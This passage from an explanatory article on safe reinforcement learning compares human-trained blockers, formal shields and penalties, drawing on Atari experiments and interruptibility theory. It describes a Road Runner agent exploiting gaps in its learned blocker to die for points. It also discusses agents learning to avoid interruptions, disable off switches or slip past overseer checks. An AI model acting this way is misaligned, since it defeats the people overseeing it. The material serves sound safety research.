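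Doing nothing when the overseer blocks an action may be unsafe. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that "no action" usually counts as one of the actions and can be as dangerous as any other. An example from Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, is a good test of whether doing nothing is safe. An agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-liter hot-water tank. Up to 1 liter per second flows out, and 1 to 2 liters per second flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

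Suppose the tank is down to 2 liters, the valve has been closed for a while, and the agent proposes to keep it closed. That could empty the tank in two seconds.

- **A fixed action** works only on one side. "Open" saves the tank at 2 liters. At 98 liters with the valve open, "open" is the very action that the overseer has to block, and the tank could overflow within a second. "Close" fails at the other end.
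- **A lookup table** handles both cases if it replaces "closed" with "open" and "open" with "closed". But suppose the agent opened the valve a second ago at 95 liters, and the level is now 97. Leaving it open for the required time could cause an overflow, and closing it breaks the rule about wear. No entry in the table is safe.
- **Choosing again** gives the same results as the table when there are only two actions, provided the blocker's scores are right. In the 97-liter case, both actions are unacceptable, and the one with the lower score goes through anyway. Never blocking the least suspect action ensures that the agent can act, but not that the action is safe.

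The mistake in the 97-liter case was opening the valve at 95 liters, and no replacement rule can undo it.

Choosing again also takes time. Abel and colleagues tested the idea in a grid of squares with lava pits. An agent that tried to step into lava stayed where it was, received a reward of −200 or less, and chose again. Nothing else in the grid moved in the meantime, but a real tank keeps draining while the agent reconsiders. The delay hardly matters for a computer choosing between two valve positions, but a car at 80 km/h travels more than 2 meters in a tenth of a second. When there's no time to work out which actions are safe, Krasowski and colleagues consider a prepared failsafe action the only feasible choice.

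They also compared replacement with two other approaches. Projection executes the safe action closest to the proposed one, so a dangerously sharp turn becomes the sharpest safe turn. Masking lets the agent choose only from safe actions. On simulated tasks with a pendulum and a small drone, all three kept the agents safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. But those tests used a mathematical model to verify which actions were safe, and a learned blocker has no such model.

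### What the scheme needs in order to work

The environment has to be slow enough for a human to intervene, at least in the first phase. Saunders and colleagues slowed their games down and restored the usual speed after the handover. Unlike traffic, many computer tasks can be slowed down in the same way, although learning may then take too long. If nobody has time to review a proposed action, as Christiano's *Learning with Catastrophes* assumes, a reviewer can still judge invented transcripts before the agent takes its first real action.

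Every state the agent reaches must also have a safe alternative, so the overseer has to keep the agent out of irrecoverable states. This is easy with a Pong paddle but hard with a truck on a slippery road. Evans suggests blocking actions well before they become dangerous. A wide margin allows for human error and may make the rule easier for the blocker to learn, but it also restricts the agent more.

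The human overseer must be able to recognize the danger from what they see, and it must come up while they are still watching. In *Q&A with William Saunders*, Saunders says a full handover may be impossible in many domains because some actions and situations appear only late in training. He adds that when the overseer is part of the agent's environment, they must be able to block any action that would harm or manipulate them or interfere with the channel they use to intervene. An email assistant that can edit the overseer's approval queue would fail this requirement.

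The hardest condition to meet is that the blocker must be almost perfectly reliable after it takes over. The human is supposed to keep overseeing the agent until the blocker does well on labeled examples held back from its training, but there are too few of these to establish that it almost never misses. Saunders and colleagues had about 120 labeled catastrophes for Pong. Even if a blocker caught 120 new ones without a miss, a 95% confidence bound would still allow it to miss about 2.5% of similar cases. An agent that proposes 1,000 catastrophic actions over a long training run could then cause 25 catastrophes. To show that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000, developers would need the blocker to catch about 30,000 new catastrophic proposals without a miss. The Pong blocker may well have been that reliable, because the rule it had to learn was so simple, but a test on 120 catastrophes could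 not have confirmed it.

### Using the same blocker with other agents

The blocker takes only the state and the proposed action as inputs, regardless of how the agent chose the action, so developers can attach a trained blocker to another agent in the same environment. Saunders and colleagues point out that this helps researchers, who often try many algorithms on one task and would otherwise need new human oversight for each. The blocker also protects the second agent from the start, whereas a human had to oversee the original agent for hours.

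A trained blocker can be reused with a new agent only if that agent has the same set of actions and the blocker receives the same kind of images. Distribution shift also limits reuse, because a blocker trained on a clumsy agent's mistakes may not have been trained on the situations a more skilled agent reaches. The same problem can arise as the original agent improves, but reuse makes it worse. The Pong blocker worked with every agent that Saunders and colleagues tried, but there are few ways to enter the forbidden zone in Pong.

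### Shields computed from a formal specification

A learned blocker generalizes from examples. Alshiekh and colleagues instead compute the overseer from a written safety rule and a model of the environment, and call the result a shield. They write the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. For the water tank it begins

$$\mathsf{G}(\text{level} > 0) \wedge \mathsf{G}(\text{level} < 100) \wedge \mathsf{G}\big((\text{open} \wedge \mathsf{X}\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (\mathsf{XX}\,\text{close} \wedge \mathsf{XXX}\,\text{close})\big),$$

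where $\mathsf{G}$ means "at every step" and $\mathsf{X}$ means "at the next step". The last part requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds, and a matching part covers opening.

The model, or abstraction, describes how the environment might behave in just enough detail to judge safety. For the tank, it includes the limits on inflow and outflow but not the heater's energy use, which the agent is trying to reduce. The model must be conservative, meaning that it allows for everything the real environment might do.

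The computation treats safety as a game between the agent and a hostile environment. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, describes a standard method. It starts with the states that break the rule, then adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into one of those, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. The shield then allows exactly those actions that are certain to keep the agent out of all these states. For the tank, it forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 liters. A human watching for an imminent overflow would miss this mistake. When someone can supply the rule and the model, a shield can therefore handle catastrophes that are not locally avoidable.

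Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield never allows a violation as long as the environment behaves as the model permits. They also prove that it blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far, the action would leave a chance of violation that the agent could not later remove. So relative to the model, a shield has no misses and no unnecessary false alarms, and developers have no threshold to choose. A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or, like HIRL's overseer, correct the agent's choice afterward. If it corrects afterward, the agent can submit a ranking of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. This resembles having the agent choose again but takes only one round.

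The proof doesn't apply when the environment departs from the model. If a burst pipe drains 5 liters per second, the tank can run dry even if the shield works as designed. The shield also needs reliable inputs. In the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, Alshiekh and colleagues read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the game's internal state. HIRL's blocker used only the picture. The overview gives the related example of a drone. A shield can keep the drone out of every state marked "collision", but it can't ensure that the vision system recognizes an obstacle.

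Later methods require less in advance but usually guarantee less. Some shields allow an action if the chance of disaster within a set number of steps would stay below a limit, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible afterward. In the overview's example of a drone flying between buildings in gusty wind, agents allowed a 3% or 5% risk learned faster and earned more reward than one allowed none, which had to fly a long way around. But such a shield checks each action separately, so the total risk over many actions can far exceed the limit.

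Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, used the game emulator itself instead of a written model. They wrote 42 safety properties for 31 games and found that all six trained agents they tested violated 24 of them. Before each move, their shield tries every sequence of actions for a limited number of steps and blocks moves that could lead to a violation. This fixed the simplest failures, such as walking out of bounds, for every agent. The guarantee covers only the steps the shield looks ahead, and the method requires an environment that can be run forward and then returned to an earlier state.

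Other shields learn the model from experience. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a shield that guarantees safety with high confidence during learning and shows that shields built on single best estimates of the probabilities can violate the safety rule. *RECREG* (2026) includes a version for deep reinforcement learning whose guarantee holds only if the learned model is well calibrated. For small grid worlds, the tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model with a single command. Shields can handle models with billions of states, according to the overview, but real applications may need far more.

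A formal shield is the better choice when people can state the rule exactly and know the limits of what the environment can do, as with tanks, valves and some robots. A learned blocker is useful when people can recognize the danger but can't define it, as with an insulting email. Many tasks involve both kinds of danger. A company could use a fixed rule to stop an AI assistant from sending the payroll file to any outside address except the accountant's. That rule would not stop the assistant from pasting the salaries into a message, so the company would also need an overseer who understands what the message says.

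## The Atari experiments

Saunders and colleagues tried HIRL on three Atari games: Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner. They wanted each agent to learn its game without a single catastrophe. The agents in Pong and Space Invaders did so. The Road Runner agent still had catastrophes, but HIRL cut their rate by a factor of 50.

Abel and colleagues had already tested blocking in Catcher, a simplified Pong in which the agent receives numbers instead of a picture. Catcher contains no dangers, so they added a speed limit for the paddle and a large penalty for breaking it. Over 16 trials, an agent that their program kept from speeding did much better than an unprotected one, which did not surprise them. The Atari experiments were a harder test because a classifier trained on only a few hours of human decisions had to do the blocking for the rest of training.

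### Three games and three invented catastrophes

Saunders and Sastry acted as the overseers themselves. They modified a standard Atari test environment so that a person could block actions during play. They then watched each new agent play in slow motion for about 4.5 hours, after which the blocker took over for 12 to 24 hours. In Pong, judging a frame took about 0.8 seconds.

The agents in Pong and Road Runner used A3C, an algorithm that learns a probability for each action. Their networks also had a memory of earlier frames. The Space Invaders agent used Double DQN, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring and usually picks the action with the highest estimate.

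Nobody minds if an Atari agent dies a million times, so the researchers had to decide what would count as a catastrophe.

| Game | Agent | Catastrophe | Last-moment remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | A3C | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | Move up |
| Space Invaders | Double DQN | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Don't fire |
| Road Runner | A3C | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | Run away from the Coyote |

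Saunders and colleagues chose these catastrophes because all three are locally avoidable: the last-moment remedies in the table are enough to prevent them.

The catastrophes differ in how they affect the score. In Pong, the agent has no reason to avoid the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the barriers protect the agent, so it usually does better to leave them alone. A player might shoot a slit through a barrier and attack from behind it, but the agent didn't appear to use this strategy, and blocking it didn't hurt the agent's performance. In Road Runner, dying is normally bad for the player, but an agent can find ways to raise its score by dying.

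Collecting examples was also difficult in Space Invaders. The agent starts each episode on the left. Once the human had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it learned to stay to the left of that barrier, where firing brought no penalty. For many episodes it never went under the middle or right barriers, so the human had no chance to block a shot at either. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for enough examples would take 70 hours. Instead they alternated between starting the agent on the left, in the center and on the right, and went back to the normal start after the handover. With the varied starts, the human labeled about 40,000 frames in four hours, according to a short version of the study published in 2018.

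### Zero catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders

Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, the Pong and Space Invaders agents caused none and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

In Saunders and colleagues' experiments, blocked agents improved faster and scored much higher than agents that received only a penalty. Blocking could have made the games harder to learn because it changes what the agent's actions do, but they saw no sign of this problem. For example, when a blocked agent tries to fire at its barrier, no shot appears. In *Q&A with William Saunders*, Saunders suggests that blocking may help learning even in a simulator because a catastrophe can end a run early or leave it in a failed state for a long time.

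Zero catastrophes is a strong result only if the blocker had many chances to fail. The published plots for Pong extend to about 16 million frames. After the first 200,000 frames, the agent proposed a catastrophic action about once in every 100,000, or about 160 times over the rest of the run. It proposed them far more often at the start, and if the initial rate of one in 166 had lasted until frame 200,000, the blocker would have faced about 1,100 more. A single run therefore tested the blocker on between about 160 and 1,250 catastrophic proposals. Even if it caught all 1,250, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate would be about 1 in 400, compared with about 1 in 40 for a perfect score on 120 examples.

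### Attaching the Pong blocker to other agents

Saunders and colleagues trained the Pong blocker on the decisions of a human watching one A3C agent. They then attached it to A3C agents with different networks and settings, to a Double DQN agent, and to a "catastrophe loving" agent, which they had trained on a version of Pong that rewarded it for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped every catastrophe, and all the agents still mastered the game.

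The hardest of these tests used an agent that had already earned rewards in the forbidden zone. It tended to head there, so it presumably proposed catastrophic moves far more often than a new agent would. But it had learned to enter the zone when nothing was in its way, not to get past a blocker. With the blocker attached, every blocked attempt brought a penalty, which gave the agent a reason to stop trying. Pong also offers few ways into the zone.

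So the test is good evidence that the blocker had learned the rule and not just the habits of one agent. It is weaker evidence about an agent that keeps earning more whenever it gets past the blocker, as the Road Runner agent did.

### How the Road Runner agent got past its blocker

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that runs along a road while the Coyote constantly chases it. The bird scores points by eating birdseed and by knocking out the Coyote. On Level 1, the bird can easily stay alive by running away.

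Researchers already knew that agents discover a "score exploit" in this game. If the bird dies at the right time, it repeats part of Level 1. An agent can score more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master, so it learns to get itself killed. A human player would soon see that learning Level 2 leads to a higher score, but the agent improves in small steps, and each step away from the exploit lowers its score. A blocker that prevented every death on Level 1 would eliminate the exploit.

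With the first blocker that Saunders and colleagues describe in detail, the death rate stayed very low for 16 million frames, apart from a few spikes, and then rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the blocker still prevented the usual exploit, but the agent had found another one. It ran along the very top of the screen to the top right corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Road Runner looks different at the top of the screen, which presumably led the blocker to misclassify what was happening.

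The agent could find this exploit without any plan to deceive the blocker:

1. A3C chooses actions partly at random, so the agent occasionally tries a new way of dying.
2. If the blocker recognizes the danger, it stops the action and gives the agent a penalty, which makes similar attempts less likely.
3. If the blocker misses it, the bird dies and the agent receives no penalty. When the timing is right, the agent also gets the extra points for repeating the level.
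4. Training makes the actions that led to those points more likely, so the agent returns to the same spot and dies there again.

Saunders and colleagues describe this as a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Usually someone designs such inputs to fool the classifier, but nobody designed these. In preliminary experiments, agents had found different examples that fooled an even earlier version of the blocker.

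The failure also came long after the human had stopped watching. The blocker was trained on 20,000 frames, and the agent took about 16 million to find the new exploit. A developer who checked the death rate after 10 million frames would have had little reason to call the human back.

After the failure, the researchers searched those 20,000 frames for mistakes in their own labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting the mistakes, then retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

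### Separating the agent's search from the labeling mistakes

In Road Runner, the agent found a profitable gap in the blocker, so the failure is often a useful example of an agent finding a weakness in its overseer. But mistaken labels may have created many of the blocker's gaps. If the agent's skill at finding gaps were the whole explanation, 20 minutes of relabeling would not be expected to help so much.

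The agent's reward is the best evidence that it was exploiting the blocker. During the earlier spikes in the death rate, the reward fell, so the agent gained nothing from the deaths the blocker missed. After 16 million frames, the agent died more often because dying now increased its reward. Labeling mistakes alone cannot explain this change, since the labels and the blocker stayed the same throughout the run while the agent changed.

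The improvement suggests that wrong labels contributed to the blocker's failure, because the researchers corrected existing frames and did not add examples of the new way of dying. If the blocker had failed only because its training data contained nothing like the top right corner, correcting the old labels should have made little difference. The blocker may have missed the danger in the corner because frames showing a similar danger were labeled "safe", or because the mistakes made it worse at recognizing danger in general.

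But the death rates don't prove that the new labels closed this gap. The rate of 0.002 is an average over a run with a long quiet period followed by a period at close to 0.005. If there were almost no deaths in the quiet period, the agent must have used the exploit for about 40% of the run. The average after retraining could be low because the blocker now recognized the danger in the corner, or because the agent never happened to try the exploit. Testing the retrained blocker on the recorded deaths from the corner would distinguish these explanations.

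Correcting the labels took little effort and worked well, and developers should check labels before they hand over to a blocker. Here, the researchers checked them only after the agent had died tens of thousands of times. Even with the repaired blocker, the agent died at a rate of 0.0001 deaths per frame, which would mean about 1,600 deaths in 16 million frames. Those deaths could come from more labeling mistakes, situations the data didn't cover, or a network too small to learn the rule.

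### What three games can establish

Saunders and colleagues conclude that HIRL works when catastrophes are simple and is less successful when they are diverse. This is plausible, because a Pong blocker needs to learn the position of a line and a Space Invaders blocker the position of three barriers, while in Road Runner the Coyote can catch the bird in many places.

The results from the three games fit another explanation equally well. Road Runner was the only game in which the agent could raise its score by causing the catastrophe, and the only one in which it had to choose again after a block. In the other two, a fixed rule replaced the blocked action. With one experiment for each combination, the results can't show how much each difference mattered. Researchers could separate them by rewarding a Pong agent for every entry into the forbidden zone that the blocker misses, or by changing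 Road Runner so that dying never raises the score. If the Pong blocker still prevented every entry, that would be much stronger evidence that a blocker can safely take over from human overseers when catastrophes are simple.

The overseers had an unusually easy job because they had written the rules themselves, and they had a strong interest in labeling carefully. They still made enough mistakes in Road Runner to affect the result. Hired overseers applying a vaguer rule, such as "block any offensive message", would probably make more.

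In all three games, a new agent also runs into the catastrophe at the start, so a few hours of watching produced the examples the blocker needed. Saunders and colleagues say the labor would have increased by orders of magnitude if the human had needed to watch until the Road Runner agent reached Level 2. Even in Space Invaders, where the danger was present from the first episode, they had to move the agent around to collect enough examples. Moving an agent around is easy in a game, but nobody can safely place a real car in each kind of emergency.

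In the 2018 version, Saunders and colleagues call the catastrophes "artificially defined" and present only Pong and Space Invaders, where their scheme prevented every catastrophe. The longer paper also includes Road Runner, and those results are more informative because they show what happens when an agent benefits from the blocker's mistakes.

### Later tests of learned blockers

The most direct attempt to repeat the study is a public experiment log, *Complete Pong Experiments (A3C)*. It compares agents with 20,000 or 50,000 steps of oversight before the blocker takes over, unprotected agents, and agents with a perfect blocker. The experimenter expected longer oversight to reduce catastrophes and slow learning, but described the results as preliminary, so they neither confirm nor undermine the original finding.

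Other researchers have used blockers like HIRL's in different environments, with weaker results. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani et al., 2019) tested them in two small grid worlds, one with squares of fire and one with an island surrounded by water. A human blocked dangerous moves for up to 1,000 steps, and a blocker then took over for the rest of about 1,200 episodes. The blocker reduced catastrophes from 162 to 54 in the fire world, but only from 188 to 157 on the island.

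The island result is surprising because the blocker provided very little protection, even though one trained on 1,000 steps had caught 96% of the catastrophic actions in a held-out test. If it still missed only 4%, 157 catastrophes would imply about 3,900 attempts, or more than three per episode. The agent may have made that many, since it can try again after a blocked move. The blocker may also have become less accurate as the agent reached situations that differed from the test.

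Prakash and colleagues got better results when the agent began by learning a model of the environment and using it to plan. With a blocker, this agent had 7 catastrophes in the fire world and 22 on the island. Part of the improvement came from the agent itself, which had only 49 and 100 catastrophes without a blocker. Its early behavior also produced better training data for the blocker. On the island, blockers trained on that data caught every catastrophic action in three of four held-out tests, including the one after just 500 steps of human oversight, and 92% in the fourth. The researchers attribute this to the agent's more varied exploration, which gave the blocker a wider range of examples.

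False alarms can also limit a learned blocker. Kenton and colleagues trained agents in simulated grid worlds, where touching lava did no real harm, and then tested them on new layouts. A blocker trained on the simulated accidents reduced catastrophes there. But among agents trained on more than 100 layouts, those with the blocker reached the goal less often than those without it. The researchers suspect the blocker was stopping too many safe moves.

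**Catastrophes that need early action.** Later work suggests that choosing locally avoidable catastrophes was important to the original study's success. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested a version of HIRL on five simulated control tasks. In two of them, a puck has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area, and only the puck's brakes differ. HIRL prevented catastrophes when the puck could stop within a single step, but failed when a puck at full speed needed about 13 steps to stop. It also failed to protect a robot arm that had to avoid a bar and two four-legged robots that had to avoid barriers, although it caused far fewer catastrophes than the same learning algorithm with no blocker.

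This comparison may be somewhat unfair to HIRL. The overseers labeled only the obstacle as unsafe, so the blocker never received an example of a puck that was still clear of the obstacle but already moving too fast to stop. A human who braked early would have taught it a different rule. Xu and colleagues instead used a learned model of the environment to predict the next several steps and applied the blocker to those predictions. They then saw almost no catastrophes in either puck task.

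Giacobbe and colleagues' emulator-based shield showed a similar divide in Atari games. With a look-ahead of five steps, two trained agents satisfied every safety property whose violations a player can avoid by acting within the 10 frames beforehand. Many of the other properties require earlier action. One agent violated 26 properties in every run, with or without the shield, and the other violated 21. In Bowling, for example, a player who misses all the pins made the mistake hundreds of frames earlier.

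**Learned shields in more Atari games.** *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) tested a shield that learns to predict the game while the agent is playing. Before each move, it simulates 512 possible futures and estimates their safety about 30 steps ahead. If fewer than 99% of them look safe, a separate policy, trained only to avoid violations, chooses the action. The game labels every state as safe or unsafe, so no human has to watch. Each agent trained for 40 million frames.

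| Game | Violations include | Without shield | With shield | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | Getting hit, overheating the gun | 18,745 | 12,638 | 33% |
| DoubleDunk | Stepping out of bounds | 877,499 | 66,248 | 92% |
| Enduro | Crashing the car | 167,933 | 132,147 | 21% |
| KungFuMaster | Losing energy or a life | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97% |
| Seaquest | Getting hit, running out of oxygen | 73,641 | 40,147 | 45% |

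The shield reduced violations in every game and never lowered the best score by more than a trivial amount. In Seaquest, the best score rose from 4,860 to 145,550. But Goodall and Belardinelli ran each agent only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. An earlier shield of the same type, in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), reduced violations by 27% in Assault and 69% in Seaquest, but the best Seaquest score fell.

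These shields had far more labels than any human could provide, yet the agents still committed thousands of violations in every game. One reason is that the shield starts out untrained, so it offers little protection early on. HIRL avoids this problem by having a human block actions until the blocker is ready. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest starting with expert or previously collected data, which would give their shield some of the same advantage.

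## Blocking compared with punishing, and what a blocked agent learns

An overseer could also let every action through and take away a large amount of reward whenever the agent causes a catastrophe. This is a form of reward shaping, and it is easier than blocking because nobody has to stop an action in time. There are three main arguments for blocking anyway. An unblocked agent has to cause a catastrophe before it can be penalized for one. The reward it expects after the catastrophe may be larger than the penalty. And its network may forget the penalty as training continues.

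For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents with penalties alone in all three Atari games. A human still blocked each agent's catastrophic actions at first, as in HIRL, but after that the agent only lost reward for them. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not seem to be falling to zero in any of the games.

### Causing a catastrophe to learn about it

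An agent without human examples or an accurate model must cause at least one catastrophe before it can learn from a penalty. Penalties alone therefore cannot guarantee that it never leaks the payroll file.

This argument doesn't explain why the agents in the comparison kept causing catastrophes. A human had blocked their catastrophic actions at the start. If those blocks carried penalties, as they do in HIRL, the agents had been penalized many times for attempting such actions before they could carry one out, so they didn't need to cause a catastrophe to discover the penalty.

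### When later reward outweighs the penalty

Suppose the email assistant can send a confidential price list to a reseller, and the grateful reseller then supplies easy requests that earn an extra reward of 1 at every later step. If the assistant receives a penalty $P$ for sending the list, the total effect on its discounted reward is

$$-P + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = -P + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

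With $\gamma = 0.99$, the later rewards are worth 99, so a penalty of 50 still leaves the assistant 49 ahead. With $\gamma = 0.9$, they are worth only 9, so the same penalty outweighs them. It also outweighs them at $\gamma = 0.99$ if the easy requests stop after 50 steps, because the rewards are then worth about 39. To choose the penalty, developers need to know how much the agent could gain from a catastrophe and for how long. A penalty that is too small allows some catastrophes, as does a limit on expected cost.

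When the maximum reward is known, developers can set the penalty above it. Saunders and colleagues made the penalty in Pong 46 points larger than the best score their agents reached without oversight, and the penalty in Road Runner 15,000 points larger. No later gain could make up for a catastrophe in either game, so this argument cannot explain why those agents failed.

The failure in Space Invaders may have happened because the Double DQN agent converted every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty for shooting its own barrier could be no larger than the reward for hitting an invader. Removing that conversion would allow a larger penalty, but Saunders and colleagues warn that deep reinforcement learning does not always handle extreme rewards correctly. Their penalized Road Runner agents sometimes got stuck with a policy that killed the bird quickly, and so received repeated huge penalties.

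### Forgetting the penalty

Saunders and colleagues used Pong to investigate why an agent would repeat an action that had lost it so much reward. They counted how often an agent trained with HIRL tried to enter the forbidden zone after mastering the game. The blocker stopped these attempts, but their number indicates how many catastrophes the agent would have caused without it.

There were two likely causes. The agent might have been picking an unlikely action by chance, as A3C sometimes does, or continued training might have been changing its action probabilities. The researchers could remove the randomness by making the agent always choose its most probable action. They could stop the training by using a learning rate of zero, since the learning rate controls how far each update changes the network.

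| How the agent chooses | Attempts per episode, learning on | Attempts per episode, learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

With learning on, removing the randomness from the agent's choices increased its attempts from one in about 83 episodes to one in about 13. Presumably, when an update made "down" the most probable action near the zone, the agent now chose it every time. Turning learning off reduced the attempts with or without the randomness.

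Saunders and colleagues conclude that the agent suffered from catastrophic forgetting. Once it stays out of the zone, its recent experience contains almost no penalties. Updates that improve its play elsewhere also change what the network does near the zone, until the agent tries to enter again and receives another penalty. The experiment shows that continued learning caused most of the attempts, but not that the lack of recent penalties was the reason, because ordinary noise in the updates could disturb the policy in a similar way.

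Lipton and colleagues tested whether frequent reminders of catastrophes would solve the problem. They used a deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that stores past experience and trains on samples of it. They sampled stored catastrophes more often than other experience and saw no improvement over an ordinary DQN. Their tasks and algorithm differed from those in the Pong test, but the result suggests that remembering the catastrophe itself may not be enough.

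Forgetting is a reason for some permanent protection, but not necessarily a blocker. An agent trained with HIRL also forgets, and it stays safe only because the blocker keeps checking its actions. Developers could instead stop training the agent once it has learned its task, though that wouldn't make training any safer. Or they could keep a permanent record of danger and use it to calculate penalties.

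### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues took this last approach, and it is probably the best case for punishment. Their method, intrinsic fear, gives the agent a second network that predicts the chance of a catastrophe within the next few steps. The agent loses reward for entering a state that looks dangerous, even if nothing bad follows.

The second network, called the fear model, learns from two collections of states. When an episode ends in catastrophe, the last few states before it go into a danger collection. The earlier states, and all states from episodes without a catastrophe, go into a safe collection. Each training batch takes half its examples from each collection, so the fear model keeps training on dangerous states even when the agent has avoided them for a long time. Catastrophes are rare enough that the danger collection never has to discard anything.

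Q-learning, the method behind DQN, estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterward. After each step, it moves the estimate toward a target made up of the reward just received and the discounted value of the best next action. Intrinsic fear subtracts a third term:

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a') - \lambda F(s_{t+1}).$$

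$F$ is the fear model's output, between 0 and 1, and the fear factor $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an output of 0.8 for the next state lowers the target by 0.4. Lipton and colleagues increased $\lambda$ gradually from zero because this made training more stable.

A penalty for approaching danger could make the agent too timid. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters dangerous states with probability at most $\epsilon$, the best policy under the fear penalty loses at most $\lambda\epsilon$ in average reward. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is 0.005 per step. With $\lambda = 40$, which they used on one toy task, and the same $\epsilon$, the limit is 0.4, which is a weak guarantee. They also prove that the loss caused by errors in the fear model shrinks as its training data grows, but changes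 in the agent's policy add further error because the agent then visits different states from those in the data. Both theorems concern reward, and neither limits the number of catastrophes.

In the toy task, an agent on a hill earned more the higher it stood and died if it went over the edge. An ordinary DQN soon learned to stay on the hill, but with more training it began moving uphill in every state and fell off. With intrinsic fear, every agent stopped dying within 14 runs. Results on three Atari games were less consistent. In Asteroids, the method raised the score and reduced deaths. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the ordinary DQN never scored within the time limit, but the one with intrinsic fear learned to. In Seaquest, the method raised the score but left the death rate about the same.

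Lipton and colleagues suggest that the Seaquest agent may have found a way to exchange deaths for points. The fear factor was 0.5 in all three games, so the penalty may have been too small for Seaquest. Intrinsic fear addresses forgetting, but a later reward can still outweigh the penalty.

The fear model also needs real catastrophes to learn from, because the danger collection is empty until the agent has caused one. Developers could probably fill it instead with states in which a human had blocked an action. The fear model would then be much like HIRL's blocker. Both would be trained on the same decisions, but the fear model would set penalties instead of stopping actions, so an agent could have both.

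### When the executed action is not the proposed one

Blocking creates a difficulty that penalties alone do not, because learning algorithms normally assume that the agent's chosen action produced the result. If the Pong agent proposes "down" and the blocker sends "up" instead, the paddle rises, and the agent could draw the wrong lesson about either action.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, describe this situation by adding one element to the usual decision process:

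$$\tilde{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{P}_A, \mathcal{R}, \gamma).$$

A modified-action Markov decision process adds $\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ to an ordinary Markov decision process. This is the probability that the environment receives action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Without an overseer, it equals the policy's own probability of choosing $a$ in $s$.

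Suppose that just above the forbidden zone, the Pong agent's policy gives "up" a probability of 0.5, "stay" 0.2 and "down" 0.3. A blocker that replaces "down" with "up" changes the executed probabilities to 0.8, 0.2 and 0. If the agent instead has to keep choosing until it picks another action, they become about 0.71, 0.29 and 0. Because $\mathcal{P}_A$ can depend on the whole policy, the definition also covers an overseer who checks how the agent would behave in other situations before deciding whether to let it act, as well as accidental changes, such as a damaged motor that no longer follows commands.

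A blocked agent could respond in two undesirable ways. It could steer toward states where the overseer interferes less, for example by hiding or by disabling an off switch. It could also change its proposed action or its policy so that the overseer's check no longer catches it. Langlois and Everitt show that whether an agent learns either behavior depends on its learning algorithm.

### Learning as if the interruptions will stop

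In an earlier paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how to keep an agent from adapting to interruptions at all. They describe a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or do the more important job of fetching boxes from outside. It often rains, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay indoors even though its owners would prefer it to go out. Deleting the interrupted episodes from its training data doesn't reliably help, because that can introduce another bias.

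Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if its policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They use a tiny decision problem to show how an agent can fail to do this, and the email assistant can illustrate it. For each request, the assistant can send a standard reply, which earns 0.9 and closes the request. It can also send a personal reply, which earns 1 and leads to a follow-up message that earns another 1. The overseer takes over half of the follow-ups, and the assistant then earns 0 for that step. With a discount factor of 0.5, the values are:

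- **Personal replies, no takeovers:** $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$.
- **Standard replies:** $0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + \dots = 1.8$.
- **Personal replies, with takeovers:** at most $1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75$. The last 0.5 is the value of all later steps if the overseer never takes over again.

An assistant that takes the interruptions into account will therefore send only standard replies. It never reaches a follow-up, so the overseer never takes over, and the assistant has no reason to change its behavior when the overseer leaves.

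Q-learning avoids this result. Its target uses the value of the best next action, even if the overseer blocks that action, so it values the personal reply at 2. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of the next action the environment actually received, so half of its updates for the personal reply include the takeover, and it settles on standard replies. Orseau and Armstrong make Sarsa safely interruptible by drawing the next action in the update from the agent's own policy instead.

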